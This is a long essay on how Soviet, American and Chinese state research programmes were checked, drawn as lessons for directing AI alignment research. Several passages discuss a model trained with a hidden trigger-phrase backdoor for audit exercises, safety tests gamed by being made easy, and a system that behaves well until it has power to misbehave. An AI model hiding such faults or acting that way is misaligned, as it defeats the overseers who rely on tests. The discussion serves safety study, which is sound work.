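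Nobody can promise the result of research, so the lawmakers had to decide who would bear the loss when it failed. They feared that institutes would be too timid, so their model contract made the customer pay even for unsuccessful work. This sensibly removed the penalty for honest failure, but the payment also didn't depend on how valuable the result was or how long the factory took to use it, and the sanctions for poor work were weak. Factories protected themselves by ordering small projects that could not endanger their production plans. Martens thinks contract bargaining probably became a search for modest results that would let both sides meet their targets.

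This kind of gaming doesn't require a false report. An AI safety team and the developers whose model it examines could do it by agreeing on a test that is real but easy to pass.

In 1969 the government tightened the rules. The customer now had to state where and how it would use the result, outside experts could judge whether the work met the contract's technical standards, and a customer who thought a project hopeless could stop it and pay only the expenses incurred so far. Developers still had little incentive to share good results with other factories. A factory in Riga had spent more than 300,000 rubles developing a plastic part for electric motors, but under the 1961 rules it could charge other factories no more than 7,000 rubles for the technology, though some of them saved over 200,000 rubles a year with it. One official proposed a "socialist licence" that would let inventing organisations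 collect royalties. A prominent jurist declared the idea incompatible with socialist economics, and the new rules still excluded development costs from the price.

*The Political Economy of a Soviet Military R&D Failure* (Harrison, 2003) summarises the economist Joseph Berliner's view that Soviet research organisations accomplished technological missions well, regardless of cost, but were poor at work that had to benefit the economy. This distinction helps to explain why the same country could be good at rockets and bad at other kinds of research. A frightened ruler would certainly treat AI safety as a mission and spend freely on it. But he would also need the people building his AI systems to adopt a safety method that slowed them down. Soviet managers resisted new products for a similar reason, since a new product disrupted production and brought them little reward.

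### Steam turbines for aircraft

Harrison's study examines how Soviet engineers tried and failed to power aircraft with steam turbines between 1932 and 1939. He reconstructs the attempt from defence industry and Red Army records in two Moscow archives, including plans, reports, memoranda and a verbatim record of a ministerial review in August 1936.

A steam-powered aircraft seemed less odd then than it does now. Aircraft with piston engines and propellers were approaching their limits of speed and altitude, and nobody knew what would replace them. Steam turbines already drove ships and power stations reliably, on cheap fuel. In an aircraft, an oil-fired boiler would make steam to spin a turbine, which would turn the propeller. A condenser would change the steam back into water, because an aircraft cannot take on more water in flight. Companies in America, Britain, France and Germany worked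 on similar engines.

The engines were too heavy. A typical Soviet design was projected to weigh one kilogram per horsepower, when a mass-produced piston engine of the mid-1930s weighed 0.8 kilograms and newer ones were getting lighter. Some designers intended their engines for the TB-7, a heavy bomber. With a boiler and turbine in the fuselage and condensers filling the wings, it would have had little space for fuel, crew or bombs.

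Harrison counts ten or eleven major projects, depending on the method, spread over eleven establishments. By the end of 1937 they had cost about 20 million rubles. Spending of up to 4 million rubles a year would have paid for as many as 1,300 workers, and was about 5 per cent of actual Soviet spending on military research in 1936 and 1937. The sum was small, but it probably exceeded Soviet spending on jets and rockets in the same years, and there were roughly as many projects as in the rest of the world combined.

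The engineers had a reason to ask for too little money and promise too much, because the first instalment was the hardest to get. V. T. Tsvetkov, an engineer at the aviation institute in Kharkov, began with a design for a 15,000-horsepower turbine, which nobody ever built. The largest piston engines then in production made little more than 1,000 horsepower. His next design was for 6,000 horsepower, which he later cut to 3,000. He may have been exaggerating or merely hopeful, and the officials who paid him couldn't tell which.

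Mikhail Kaganovich, the deputy minister who chaired the review of August 1936, had helped Tsvetkov get a government decree three years earlier. At the review he complained that Tsvetkov had now come back to say "There's a turbine but no boiler". He told the engineers they might as well put a railway locomotive in an aircraft, and offered one of them a TB-7 to smash to pieces if it would first rise 100 metres on steam. He also said he could not sit for three years and see no results.

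The engineers asked for time and got it, and work on steam turbines continued for about three more years. Suppression of criticism cannot explain this, because the leadership had plainly heard the bad news and the man who controlled the funding had raised the decisive objection himself.

Harrison explains it mainly by sunk costs, which are costs that nobody can recover. *The Market for Inventions* gives an example with invented figures. Suppose a project costs 100,000 rubles a year, should take two years, and has a 25 per cent chance of producing something worth a million. Its expected value is 250,000 and its cost 200,000, so an official approves it. If he had known that it needed three years, he would have refused. After two years without a result, he lowers the chance of success to 20 per cent, which reduces the expected value to 200,000. But the designers say that another 100,000 will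 finish the project, so continuing looks better than starting did.

The first three rows of the table are Harrison's example. In the remaining rows, which extend it, the official grows steadily more doubtful and the designers ask each time for one last year.

| When the official decides | Chance of success | Expected value | Cost still to pay | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start, expecting two years | 25% | 250,000 | 200,000 | Fund |
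| At the start, expecting three years | 25% | 250,000 | 300,000 | Refuse |
| After two years | 20% | 200,000 | 100,000 | Continue |
| After three years | 15% | 150,000 | 100,000 | Continue |
| After four years | 11% | 110,000 | 100,000 | Continue |
| After five years | 9% | 90,000 | 100,000 | Stop |

By the time he stops, the official has paid 500,000 rubles for something he valued at 250,000 when he began. Each decision to continue was reasonable given his belief that one more year would be enough. That belief was wrong each time, and it came from the people he was paying. He could have avoided most of the loss by holding to the original deadline, but he cannot bind himself to do that. The same inability to commit produces the ratchet effect.

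An alignment programme would be vulnerable to this too. A method that has already taken years of work will seem to need little more, and the team that developed it will know best how much remains.

### Judging claims that officials could not check

A steam project could fail because the idea was bad, it had too little money or somebody ran it badly. Officials tried hard to find out which, but Harrison doubts that they could have succeeded. Even with hindsight, he declines to say which projects were also badly led.

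Soviet officials gave modest sums to several teams and compared their progress. They paid in instalments, demanded reports, held reviews and asked specialists for opinions. They also listened to rivals, who were eager to talk. In December 1937 N. M. Sinev, the acting director of one design bureau, sent a memorandum on six steam projects. He blamed their slow progress on "cottage-industry" methods, proposed bringing all the teams together in Moscow, and asked for another 10 million rubles. In 1938 the ministry proposed concentrating the work at a boiler and turbine institute in Leningrad instead. Sinev protested to the prime minister and others that the institute didn't understand aviation and was bad even at designing turbines for power stations. The institute still won control of the technology, which was about to disappear.

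Each side exposed the other's weaknesses, but both wanted more money for steam. An engineer may get a rival's budget by saying that the rival mismanaged a good idea, but he may lose his own budget by saying that the idea is bad. Competing AI safety teams could likewise criticise one another for years without questioning an assumption they all depend on.

The specialist opinions had a related defect. Late in 1937 the ministry asked V. V. Uvarov to assess a combined gas-and-steam turbine at Factory No. 18. He pointed out its weaknesses and advised the ministry to end the work, because other teams were already doing the same thing. The advice was sound, since every steam project for aircraft failed. But Uvarov designed gas turbines and competed for the same sort of funding, so the ministry had no simple way to separate his judgement from his interests.

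The most useful evidence was physical. In 1937 engineers prepared a turbine for installation in a TB-7, and by the end of the year everyone recognised that the attempt had failed. Ministries dropped five of the six remaining projects during 1938, and by 1940 none was left. Harrison found only one formal decision to close a project for lack of progress, while the others just stopped appearing in the plans.

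Harrison judges that the Soviets ended their steam turbine project at the right time. Two American companies and one in London were still working on steam turbines for aircraft around 1943, when jet aircraft had already flown. Harrison also looked for signs that Soviet leaders had kept bad projects going to buy the engineers' loyalty. If they had, he would have expected ministers to excuse failure and praise the effort. He found sarcasm from Kaganovich instead, and concludes that the officials wanted engines.

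Both findings count against the simple claim that a dictatorship cannot admit a technical failure. The comparison with the West is weaker than it sounds, though, because it rests on three foreign ventures, and because the Soviet officials seem to have lost patience more than they correctly diagnosed the problem. Impatient officials can also drop good ideas. Still, the Soviet officials did stop, and they could do so because it was easy to see whether an aircraft had risen 100 metres. Kaganovich could ask for that test without understanding turbines, but there is no test that plain for whether a future AI system is obedient.

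The penalties for failing were also fairly mild here, and much milder than those rocket engineers faced. Sinev went on to become a leader of the uranium industry. The police are known to have arrested only one steam engineer, A. Iu. Vinblad, who received eight years in a labour camp in 1940 for espionage. Harrison thinks Vinblad would more likely have been charged with sabotage if the turbines had been the reason.

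### Rival teams and the jet engine

Harrison's companion study covers jet engines and rockets for aircraft from 1932 to 1946. He counts 18 major projects at about 15 establishments. The army and the ministries let the teams compete for money, and he calls this a quasi-market because the state created it and could close it at any time.

Rivalry helped most when someone with a different idea could look for another sponsor. Arkhip Liul'ka started in 1936 on a steam turbine project in Kharkov and soon decided that steam had no future in aviation. He proposed a turbojet, an engine in which the exhaust drives a turbine that compresses the incoming air. His superiors would not back him directly, so he sought support in Moscow, talked his way into a meeting with Kaganovich, and wrote to the prime minister. He got proper funding at the end of 1939. He had more than one chance of approval because there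 were several possible sponsors, as in Sah and Stiglitz's polyarchy, even though they all worked for the same state.

But it took Liul'ka three years, and then the war interrupted him. In 1941 the authorities shelved the turbojet in favour of a rocket-powered fighter, a project that ended in catastrophe in early 1943. Liul'ka appealed to Stalin in May 1942 and was allowed to return to his engine, but most such appeals failed. By 1945 he had got roughly as far as the British inventor Frank Whittle had in 1939.

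Rivalry also gave engineers reasons to hide their work from one another, whereas the people solving Polanyi's jigsaw need to see each other's progress. At the 1936 review Kaganovich learned that one steam engineer had been unable for a year to enter the factory where he was supposed to help, because nobody would give him a pass. A participant explained that each designer wanted the turbine to carry his own name. Uvarov kept naval designers away from his gas turbine, citing secrecy. Harrison thinks Uvarov was protecting his claim to have been first, but admits that a cynic might suspect a lack of progress.

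Then the purges gave criticism more serious consequences. Engineers at the main rocket institute, the forerunner of NII-3, had long disagreed over whether to develop artillery rockets or the liquid-fuelled engines that might one day reach space. In 1937 and 1938 the police arrested leading people from both sides. They shot Georgii Langemak, who had developed a famous rocket mortar, and sent Sergei Korolev, later the chief designer of Soviet missiles and spacecraft, to forced labour. The director of a smaller rocket bureau delayed his own arrest by sending Stalin slanderous allegations about the institute's head, but his own staff later turned against him.

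At the end of 1937, scientists at a geophysics institute asked the prime minister to concentrate jet research in a smaller bureau, and they blamed earlier resistance on "enemies of the people". Kaganovich consulted the new head of NII-3, who recommended NII-3 instead. The air force agreed because the smaller bureau lacked equipment, so the recommendation may well have been right. But a minister learns very little about a technology from a report calling it useless when the writer could take over the laboratory and his opponents could be shot.

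Some of the criticism of Korolev was fair. His rocket aircraft flew at no more than 140 kilometres an hour for less than two minutes, and rocket aviation contributed almost nothing to the coming war. Ten years later, his work was very important for missiles. His arrest in 1938 did not settle the dispute, and neither he nor his critics could have proved their case at the time.

Harrison offers two opposing guesses about how fear affected who did research. *The Market for Inventions* suggests that terror may have frightened off mediocre designers while the driven ones carried on. *Providing for Defense* suggests that very high standards of success may have kept out talented people who were realistic about the chance of failure, leaving cranks and frauds. The second effect seems more worrying for alignment, where a realistic researcher would give a frightened ruler the least comforting forecast.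 The archives don't show which effect was stronger.

The state's rewards were uncertain, and it could take them back. Harrison argues that good designers kept working for the credit of being first, which came from other engineers and not from the government. By 1944 the Germans and the British had solved the main problems and that credit was no longer available, so the state had to offer money. In 1948 Liul'ka received 600,000 rubles, a hundred times his monthly pay in 1946. A secret alignment programme could draw on the same motive only if its scientists could recognise one another's successes.

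The end of the quasi-market suggests that orders work when officials know what to ask for. While the answer was unknown, Stalin's officials left the initiative to the engineers. Once foreign jets were flying, they set targets and deadlines and brought in outside assessment. Their 1947 plan for aircraft engines listed 48 projects, each with a decree, technical specifications and a date. They also bought British engines and put captured German specialists to work, and the Soviet Union soon had a jet aircraft industry. Alignment researchers have no working solution to copy, unless somebody else solves the problem first and publishes the solution.

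### The army's inspectors

The army had a stronger check on weapons in production. It kept permanent teams of officers, known as military representatives, inside the factories to monitor the work and reject defective output. Harrison describes how factory managers tried to win these officers over by giving them bonuses and services, until the authorities forbade it. Managers also cited state secrecy when they refused to show the army their accounts.

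The inspectors still rejected bad weapons, so the factories looked for ways to make the army pay for the rejects. When a product also had civilian uses, some factories made it badly on purpose so they could sell the rejects to other customers for more. The system wasted a great deal, but Harrison thinks it made mass production and rapid innovation possible.

Soviet industry and a powerful customer such as the army could agree on output figures when the customer cared about them and could inspect the goods. In February 1935 the defence minister, Kliment Voroshilov, complained that heavy industry had delivered fewer guns, shells and aircraft than the 1934 plan required. The minister for heavy industry denied it, and Voroshilov ordered an investigation. It showed that his own staff had miscounted nearly everything except the aircraft, and that industry had mostly not padded its figures.

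Military representatives were not fully independent, because they worked for the army, which had ordered the weapons. But the army also had to fight with those weapons, so it had a strong reason to want honest inspectors. The arrangement worked less well for research, because officers knew less about science than about production, and Harrison thinks the gap probably widened as weapons became more complicated. As a partial substitute, the security services put German specialists to work in closed colonies after 1945, partly to compare their work with that of Soviet designers. An official who doesn't understand the research can judge one team's work against another's, unless both teams make the same mistake.

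### Mathematicians and their seminars

Soviet mathematicians kept a tradition of harsh criticism that no ministry had ordered. At Moscow State University, Israel Gelfand ran a weekly seminar for decades, starting in the 1940s. He interrupted speakers, demanded simpler explanations, and sometimes made an audience member explain the talk instead. The historian Slava Gerovitch describes such seminars as part of a parallel world that mathematicians built for themselves while officials restricted jobs, publication and foreign travel.

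Mathematics had advantages that few other subjects shared. It needs hardly any equipment, and anyone who can follow a proof can point out its errors. The party also had no strong views on topology, whereas in genetics Stalin backed Trofim Lysenko against the experts. Under a ruler who tolerated it, theoretical work on alignment might survive as mathematics did, but experiments on the largest AI systems would not, because the researchers would need the ruler's computers.

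### Where the evidence is thin

Much of the detail here comes from one historian's work on military technology. Military research was unusual in having a demanding customer and foreign rivals to compare it with. The account of civilian contracts is thinner because Martens worked from laws and published arguments before the archives opened. When Harrison wrote his survey, the army's records from after 1941 and those of the KGB and the presidency were still largely closed. Even the open files are incomplete. The rocket institute's annual reports for 1937 and 1938, the years of the purge, left the archive in the 1960s, and nobody has been able to trace them.

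The people who wrote the files also had interests of their own. Before the archives opened, historians relied heavily on the memoirs of scientists, who tended to blame ignorant and oppressive officials. The letters in the archives give the officials' side, and Harrison uses good examples from them to argue that the officials' mistrust of the scientists was rational. But suspicious officials wrote many of the files, and scientists writing to them knew they could be punished for what they admitted.

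Successful deception is the hardest thing to find in the archives. Steam turbines appear there as a failure because they never powered a Soviet aircraft. If an institute permanently fooled its ministry about something nobody could test, its papers would look just like those of an institute that had succeeded.

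## State megaprojects that delivered, and how their results were checked

State megaprojects, very large projects that a government directs towards one stated technical goal, are the strongest evidence that command research can work, because their results can be tested. An institute can mislead a ministry for years about work that nobody can test, but not about whether an atomic bomb works. Soviet scientists gave Stalin a bomb in 1949, and Chinese researchers working under orders found one of the best malaria drugs in use today. The table gives the test that finally showed whether the result was real in each of five such projects.

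| Project | Start | Decisive test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| American atomic bomb | 1942 | An explosion | Success in July 1945 |
| Soviet atomic bomb | 1945, as a crash programme | An explosion | Success in August 1949 |
| Chinese insulin synthesis | 1958 | Crystals that act on mice like natural insulin | Success in 1965 |
| Project 523, for malaria drugs | 1967 | Infected mice, then patients, free of parasites | Success in 1971 and 1972 |
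| Soviet N1 Moon rocket | Early 1960s | A launch | Four failures from 1969 to 1972 |

A ruler waiting four years for an explosion also needs to know in the meantime whether his scientists are making progress. Methods of checking progress differed a good deal between projects.

### The Soviet bomb

Lavrentii Beria ran Stalin's secret police and, after Hiroshima, the Soviet atomic project as well. He chaired its Special Committee, which had nine members, two of them physicists. More than 600,000 people worked on the project in some way by 1951, according to David Holloway, the historian who wrote *Stalin and the Bomb* (Atomic Heritage Foundation, *David Holloway’s Interview*, 2018). About one in six worked in the weapons laboratory and the plants that made plutonium and enriched uranium. Most of the others mined uranium or did construction work, and many of them were prisoners.

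Scientists were much scarcer. Chernyshev (2025), who works at the weapons laboratory and writes to celebrate it, counts about 140 physicists in the country working on nuclear questions at the end of 1945. A decree of March 1946 offered them enormous prizes, including a million rubles and the title Hero of Socialist Labour for the leader of a team that developed a proven method of making plutonium, accepted for industrial production. This target was hard to game because the method had to produce plutonium, unlike the number of research topics reported by the institutes Harrison describes.

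Beria knew no physics and worried that his scientists were deceiving him. When he came to see the first experimental reactor in December 1946, he asked how he could be sure that it was running. PBS recounts that he then asked to go closer, and became more suspicious when Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director, told him it was too dangerous. At the plutonium plant, a physicist invited him to feel that the metal was warm, and Beria replied that somebody could have heated it. Even after the explosion, he drove up to Mikhail Meshcheryakov, a witness who had also watched the American tests of 1946 as an official observer, and asked, "Did that look like what you saw in 1946?"

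Spies gave Beria a second source of information. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, had sent Moscow a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Kurchatov read the reports but could not tell most of his colleagues about them. *Stalin & the Bomb* (Carnegie Quarterly, 1995) explains that Kurchatov suggested promising lines of research in seminars, and Soviet physicists then worked through them independently. He could compare their results with the American ones.

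The physicists also checked the spies' reports. Yulii Khariton, who led the design of the Soviet bomb, told Higgins in *Cambridge man who led the Russian race for the bomb* that his team had to repeat all the American calculations in case the reports were disinformation. Late in 1945, Beria also had the physicist Yakov Terletskii question Niels Bohr, who had returned to Denmark from the United States. According to Physics Today, one question was about a possible "superbomb".

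This kind of comparison works much better when the answer is a number. Suppose the spies and the scientists are each wrong 30 per cent of the time, independently. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong sources always agree, so an answer they agree on is correct about 84 per cent of the time. But if a wrong source is equally likely to give any of ten wrong numbers, two wrong sources seldom match, and an answer they agree on is correct about 98 per cent of the time. Many questions in bomb physics have numerical answers, such as how much plutonium a bomb needs. Whether an AI system is safe to use is a yes-or-no question, and two teams can easily agree on the wrong answer, especially if both know which answer the ruler wants.

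Kurchatov's comparison was weaker than this example, because he steered his colleagues with the American results in mind. Beria's distrust also caused delays. In October 1941 Moscow received a British report that a bomb was feasible, and did nothing with it for about a year. Beria suspected a trick to make the country waste its resources, and The Independent quotes his warning to an intelligence adviser, "If this is disinformation, I'll put you all in the cellar". The German army was also approaching Moscow, which was a good reason to ignore a weapon that was years away. A scholarly review, *David Holloway. Stalin and the Bomb*, points out that Beria himself told Stalin of the Western plans in early 1942, so he can't have dismissed the reports entirely.

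Fear affected the choice of design. Khariton's team had been working on its own bomb, but after the Americans exploded theirs, the Soviet leaders and physicists decided to copy it because they knew it worked. Pyotr Kapitsa, one of the two physicists on the Special Committee, complained to Stalin that the American way was slow and expensive. Khariton joked grimly to Higgins about the "pleasures" that would have awaited them if the first test had failed. He and his colleagues also suspected that hidden teams were ready to replace them, though he never found out whether any existed. Copying first was sensible for people in their position, but it meant they didn't test a design of their own until 1951. Khariton described that bomb as much smaller than the American one and twice as powerful.

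The New York Review of Books reports that Stalin and Beria had a list of scientists to arrest if the tests failed. Holloway doubts this because nobody has found such a list, but he thinks the story gives a fair idea of what the scientists feared.

Bad news still reached Stalin. Kurchatov had promised a bomb for 1947, and Beria had to write to Stalin that the project could not meet that date. The project missed later dates too, and problems with plutonium production closed the first production reactor for a year. Kurchatov and Khariton nevertheless kept their posts. Khariton also got Beria to spare the physicist Lev Altshuler, who had openly defended genetics against Lysenko. Beria asked only whether Khariton really needed him. Kapitsa, who told Stalin that Beria was like a conductor who couldn't read the score, lost his institute but survived.

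So the project punished technical setbacks less than its reputation suggests. But Beria protected people because they were useful, as Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation, and he would have stopped once they weren't. A bomb designer was still useful after reporting a delay, but an alignment researcher might not be after reporting that the whole approach could not work.

People still argue about how much of the Soviet bomb was Soviet work. Khariton and Smirnov's *The Khariton version* rejects the claim that spies were responsible for it. Khariton thought the stolen plans had saved two or three years, which fits the estimate in Carnegie Quarterly that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without them. Stalin's state could probably have built one on command without espionage, though by then Hiroshima had shown everyone that it was possible.

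The hydrogen bomb is better evidence of discovery under command than the first bomb, when spies had helped Beria check his physicists' work, because this time the stolen design was wrong. In 1948 Fuchs passed on ideas from an American conference. The authorities showed them to a group under Yakov Zel'dovich but not to a second group under Igor Tamm. According to The New York Review of Books, Kurchatov asked Tamm to check Zel'dovich's calculation, and Tamm's group concluded that the design would not work. Andrei Sakharov, a member of Tamm's group, then proposed a different design, which Soviet scientists tested successfully in August 1953.

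Tamm's group gained from the failure of its rival's design, just as Uvarov would have gained when he advised against other people's turbines. But in Tamm's case, other physicists could redo the calculation. The Special Committee also had technical councils of leading specialists, so Beria didn't have to judge such arguments alone.

In 1955 the Soviet government founded a second weapons laboratory, in the Urals. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear security, notes that much of its work competed with that of the first. Each laboratory knew enough to spot a weak design from the other, which no minister could do. Neither was a fully independent reviewer, because both served the same state, but for many years they could also explode their warheads and measure the result.

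### Secrecy and open argument at Los Alamos

The American project began with less certainty than the Soviet one. *Technical Review to August 1944*, part of the official history of Los Alamos, says that by April 1943 experiments had not yet fully confirmed that a bomb could work. Nobody had measured how many neutrons a fission releases when a fast neutron causes it, and nobody was sure that the fissions would follow one another quickly enough. Failure on either point was extremely unlikely but possible.

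General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project for the army, wanted people to know only what their own jobs required. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, accepted strict secrecy towards the outside but wanted his scientists to talk freely among themselves. Physics Today's *Revisiting The Los Alamos Primer* describes how the physicist Robert Serber began by lecturing the group on everything then known about the physics of the bomb. Groves disliked the regular colloquia that Oppenheimer later held for the scientific staff. The government history *Final Bomb Design* attributes frustrating delays to the procurement system, which was meant to hide the laboratory's purpose.

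The largest redesign came in 1944. The laboratory had hoped to use the simplest kind of atomic bomb, a gun that fires one piece of nuclear material into another, for plutonium as well as uranium. That spring Emilio Segrè's group measured plutonium from a reactor and found that its atoms split spontaneously far more often than expected. The neutrons they gave off would start the chain reaction before the pieces had come together properly, and the bomb would blow itself apart with little effect. This threatened the project's huge investment in reactors at Hanford, in Washington state, which were being built to make plutonium. According to the Department of Energy history, the plutonium would be useful only if the laboratory could master implosion, in which explosives around a ball of plutonium squeeze it inwards from all sides.

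Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory in July 1944 to work mainly on implosion. Robert Bacher took charge of designing the bomb and George Kistiakowsky took charge of its explosives, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The laboratory had a working implosion bomb a year later.

The laboratory ruled out the plutonium gun through a measurement rather than open argument, but open argument had helped earlier. Seth Neddermeyer had proposed implosion in 1943, and Oppenheimer let him experiment with it although many of his colleagues were sceptical. When the gun failed, the laboratory could expand that work instead of starting from nothing, as it would have had to if Oppenheimer had allowed work only on the approved design.

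Richard Feynman, who worked at Los Alamos as a young physicist, later described an error that secrecy had caused. Workers at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, did not know what their material was for and were storing it in ways that could have started a chain reaction. Segrè noticed the danger on a visit. The army was reluctant to explain the physics to the plant's staff, but Oppenheimer insisted, and once the engineers understood the problem, they redesigned their procedures.

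The uranium bomb is in one respect the closest of these cases to alignment, because its designers had to get it right the first time. The Americans used it on Hiroshima without ever having exploded one like it, relying on theory and tests of the parts. Field tests with prototypes in late 1944 had eased the designers' doubts about the gun mechanism. They could rely on such tests because the physics was well understood and uranium behaves the same way in a laboratory as in a bomb. Soares objects to laboratory tests of AI because an AI system may behave differently outside the laboratory.

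The Manhattan Project had central funding, central goals and heavy secrecy, but it did not punish scientists for saying that a design would fail. Its success is good evidence that directed research can work, though rather weak evidence that research can work when scientists are afraid.

### Malaria and insulin in China

By 1967 malaria that resisted the standard drug, chloroquine, was killing and disabling many North Vietnamese soldiers, and North Vietnam asked China for help. China responded with Project 523, named after the date of a meeting in Beijing on 23 May. The project eventually involved about 500 scientists in some 60 institutes, at a time when the Cultural Revolution had driven many Chinese scientists from their work. The state ordered the project's scientists to find a drug but did not tell them which one. Some groups made new chemicals, while others searched traditional Chinese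 medicine.

In 1969 Tu Youyou began leading a group at the Academy of Traditional Chinese Medicine in Beijing. The group tested more than 380 extracts from about 200 herbs on mice infected with malaria parasites. An extract of qinghao, or sweet wormwood, looked promising at first but did much worse when the group repeated the test. Tu then read a recipe in a fourth-century medical handbook for soaking the plant in water and wringing out the juice, with no mention of boiling. She suspected that heat was destroying the active ingredient, so her group extracted it at a lower temperature. In October 1971 the new extract cleared all the parasites from the mice.

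Tests on monkeys gave the same result. In 1972 Tu and two colleagues took the extract themselves to check that it was safe, and doctors then used it to treat malaria patients successfully on the island of Hainan. The extract's active ingredient became known as artemisinin.

Other institutes could check Tu's results themselves. After she reported them at a project meeting in 1972, groups in Yunnan and Shandong extracted the compound from local plants. Their work proved useful when her group's purified drug did badly in a first small trial in 1973, apparently because the tablets did not dissolve properly. The next year doctors from Guangzhou treated patients successfully with crystals from Yunnan. In the 1980s US Army researchers extracted artemisinin from wormwood growing near Washington.

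This is probably the best evidence that command research can find something new, because nobody in 1967 knew that such a drug existed. The drug was also unusually easy to test. A technician with a microscope can count the parasites in a drop of blood and get a result in days, and a second institute can repeat the experiment with only mice and the plant. Once other institutes had tried a useless herb, a director could not have made it look effective for long.

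China's project to synthesise insulin failed under one way of organising the work and succeeded under another, with the same government in power. Biochemists in Shanghai proposed it in 1958, during the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign for rapid industrial growth. Insulin consists of two chains of amino acids, 21 in one and 30 in the other, and nobody had yet made a protein artificially. In 1959 a small group separated natural insulin into its two chains and rejoined them into an active product, which showed that making the two chains would be enough to make insulin.

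In 1960 the authorities turned insulin synthesis into a mass campaign of hundreds of people, many of them students with little training in this kind of chemistry. Teams raced to announce finished chains, but later purification and testing did not confirm the claims, and the authorities gave up the mass approach. Much smaller groups of specialists in Shanghai and at Peking University continued the work, purifying and checking their material as they went. In September 1965 they obtained crystals of synthetic insulin. Mice injected with it went into convulsions, as they do when natural insulin lowers their blood sugar too far.

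Skill mattered more than numbers of people partly because losses compound with each step. Joining 30 amino acids one after another takes 29 steps. If each step works on 90 per cent of the material, less than 5 per cent of it is correct at the end. At 98 per cent per step, more than half is correct. Chemists usually reduce the losses by joining short pieces into longer ones, but the principle is the same. Adding a hundred beginners increases the amount of material without making any step more reliable. An argument that a future AI system is safe may also depend on many steps, and ordering more people to work on it won't necessarily make any step sounder.

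The decisive test was the same in 1960 as in 1965. But the mass campaign rewarded teams for announcing chains before anyone had run that test on them, so for a while officials had announcements but no results from the test.

### The N1 rocket

The Soviet N1 rocket was meant to take cosmonauts to the Moon before the Americans got there. Its chief designer was Sergei Korolev, whom the police had sent to forced labour in 1938. It was clear to everyone what would count as success, and the country had already put the first satellite and the first human into orbit. But all four launches, between February 1969 and November 1972, failed while the first stage was firing. The second rocket fell back and destroyed its launch pad. The leadership cancelled the programme in 1974, and the Soviet public did not learn that it had existed until the late 1980s.

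The first stage had 30 engines. Some of their valves could work only once, so engineers could not test an engine and then fly it. They fired two engines from each batch of six and flew the other four if both passed. If one engine in a batch was faulty, they had only a one-in-three chance of catching it. They also never fired the complete first stage on the ground, so they could learn how the 30 engines behaved together only by launching them. Leonid Voskresensky, Korolev's deputy for testing, had argued for a stand for firing the whole stage, but Korolev refused because of the cost and delay.

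Soviet leaders knew within minutes that each N1 launch had failed, so false reports of success were not the problem. They had chosen a plan in which the first proper test came very late and each failure destroyed an entire rocket. A state can order an alignment programme in the same way, setting a deadline for the finished system and leaving no time for checks before then.

Apollo, the American Moon programme, was also a government project with a goal set from above. Its engineers fired the complete first stage of the Saturn V on a stand before flying it. Apollo also had more money and a clearer organisation, so testing was not the only difference, but the comparison is some evidence against blaming state direction itself. Chessen and Martell (2025) recommend Apollo as the model for a national AI project in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, partly because it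 was public and civilian-led. They argue that secret and highly centralised development would increase public suspicion, and they want the project they propose to invest heavily in safety research.

### Which parts of alignment have such tests

A list of famous successes is poor evidence of how often command research succeeds, because historians write mostly about the projects that worked. Schneider (1994), in *Research and Development Management*, calls the first satellite and the Soviet hydrogen bomb exceptions to the Soviet Union's usually poor record of turning research into innovations. The failed Soviet attempt to build steam turbines for aircraft would be almost unknown if Harrison had not researched it.

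The successful projects also had physical tests whose results their scientists could not argue away. Several had the advantage of knowing that the goal was attainable. Kurchatov knew from Hiroshima that an atomic bomb would work, and the insulin chemists knew that the body makes insulin and that its separated chains would join again. Project 523 succeeded without such assurance, so it isn't essential, but its researchers could find out in days whether a herb had failed and try the next one.

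Some alignment research can be organised in much the same way. One team could train a model with a hidden fault, such as a tendency to give dangerous advice when it sees a particular phrase, and a second team could try to find the fault without being told what it is. Because the first team knows the answer, a ruler who understands nothing about AI could learn within weeks whether the second team's method had worked. Researchers could also test whether a weak supervisor can catch a stronger system's mistakes, by using questions whose answers somebody already knows. Such work is close to what Carlsmith calls normal science, and the history of these projects gives no reason to think a state could not order it.

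The ruler would have to keep the teams apart, as the Soviet authorities did when they withheld the stolen hydrogen bomb design from Tamm's group. He would also have to stop the first team from planting easy-to-find faults, which it might well do if both teams answer to a director who wants successes. A third team could also plant faults, and laboratories elsewhere could repeat the exercise.

The harder step is from planted faults to faults a more capable system might develop by itself. Project 523 faced a similar step from mice to people. Tu and her colleagues took the drug first, then doctors tried it on a small number of patients, and they could have stopped if it had failed. Researchers can also release an AI system to a few users first, but a system that would misbehave only when it had enough power to get away with it could pass that trial, and the ruler could not safely discover the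 mistake through a wider release.

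## Safety research inside secret programmes

Everyone at a bomb test can see whether the bomb worked. A working safety device prevents accidents, but years can also pass without an accident when the device is useless, if nobody happens to need it. Officials can therefore believe a false assurance for a long time.

Suppose a country runs ten reactors of one type, and each has a 1-in-500 chance of a disaster every year. The country has an 82 per cent chance of getting through ten years without a disaster. With a design ten times as safe, the chance would be 98 per cent. Someone who initially thought the country was equally likely to have either design should, after ten years without a disaster, be only about 54 per cent confident that it has the safer one. Engineers therefore have to learn about rare accidents from small incidents, calculations and deliberate attempts to break things, and somebody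 then has to act on what they find. In both the Soviet reactor programme and the American weapons programme, engineers found serious faults years before their superiors dealt with them.

### What was wrong with the RBMK

The Chernobyl reactors were a Soviet type called the RBMK. In any reactor, neutrons split uranium atoms, which release heat and more neutrons. Slow neutrons split uranium much more readily than fast ones, so designers add a material that slows them. The RBMK used graphite for this, and water flowing through tubes in the graphite carried away the heat. The water also absorbed some of the neutrons. If it boiled, the steam absorbed fewer while the graphite kept slowing the rest, so the reaction sped up and boiled more water. Engineers call this a positive void coefficient, the voids being steam bubbles. In most Western power reactors, the water itself slows the neutrons, so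 boiling it away weakens the reaction.

Under one per cent of the neutrons in a reactor emerge seconds late, and these normally keep changes in power slow enough to control. Engineers call that share β and use it as a unit for disturbances. A disturbance larger than 1β lets the reaction grow without the late neutrons, and power can multiply within a second. The RBMK's designers calculated that losing the cooling water would add 2β at first and then shut the reactor down. Calculations in 1980 and 1985 gave 5β and no shutdown, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992). The report reprints the findings of a Soviet commission that went through the design papers.

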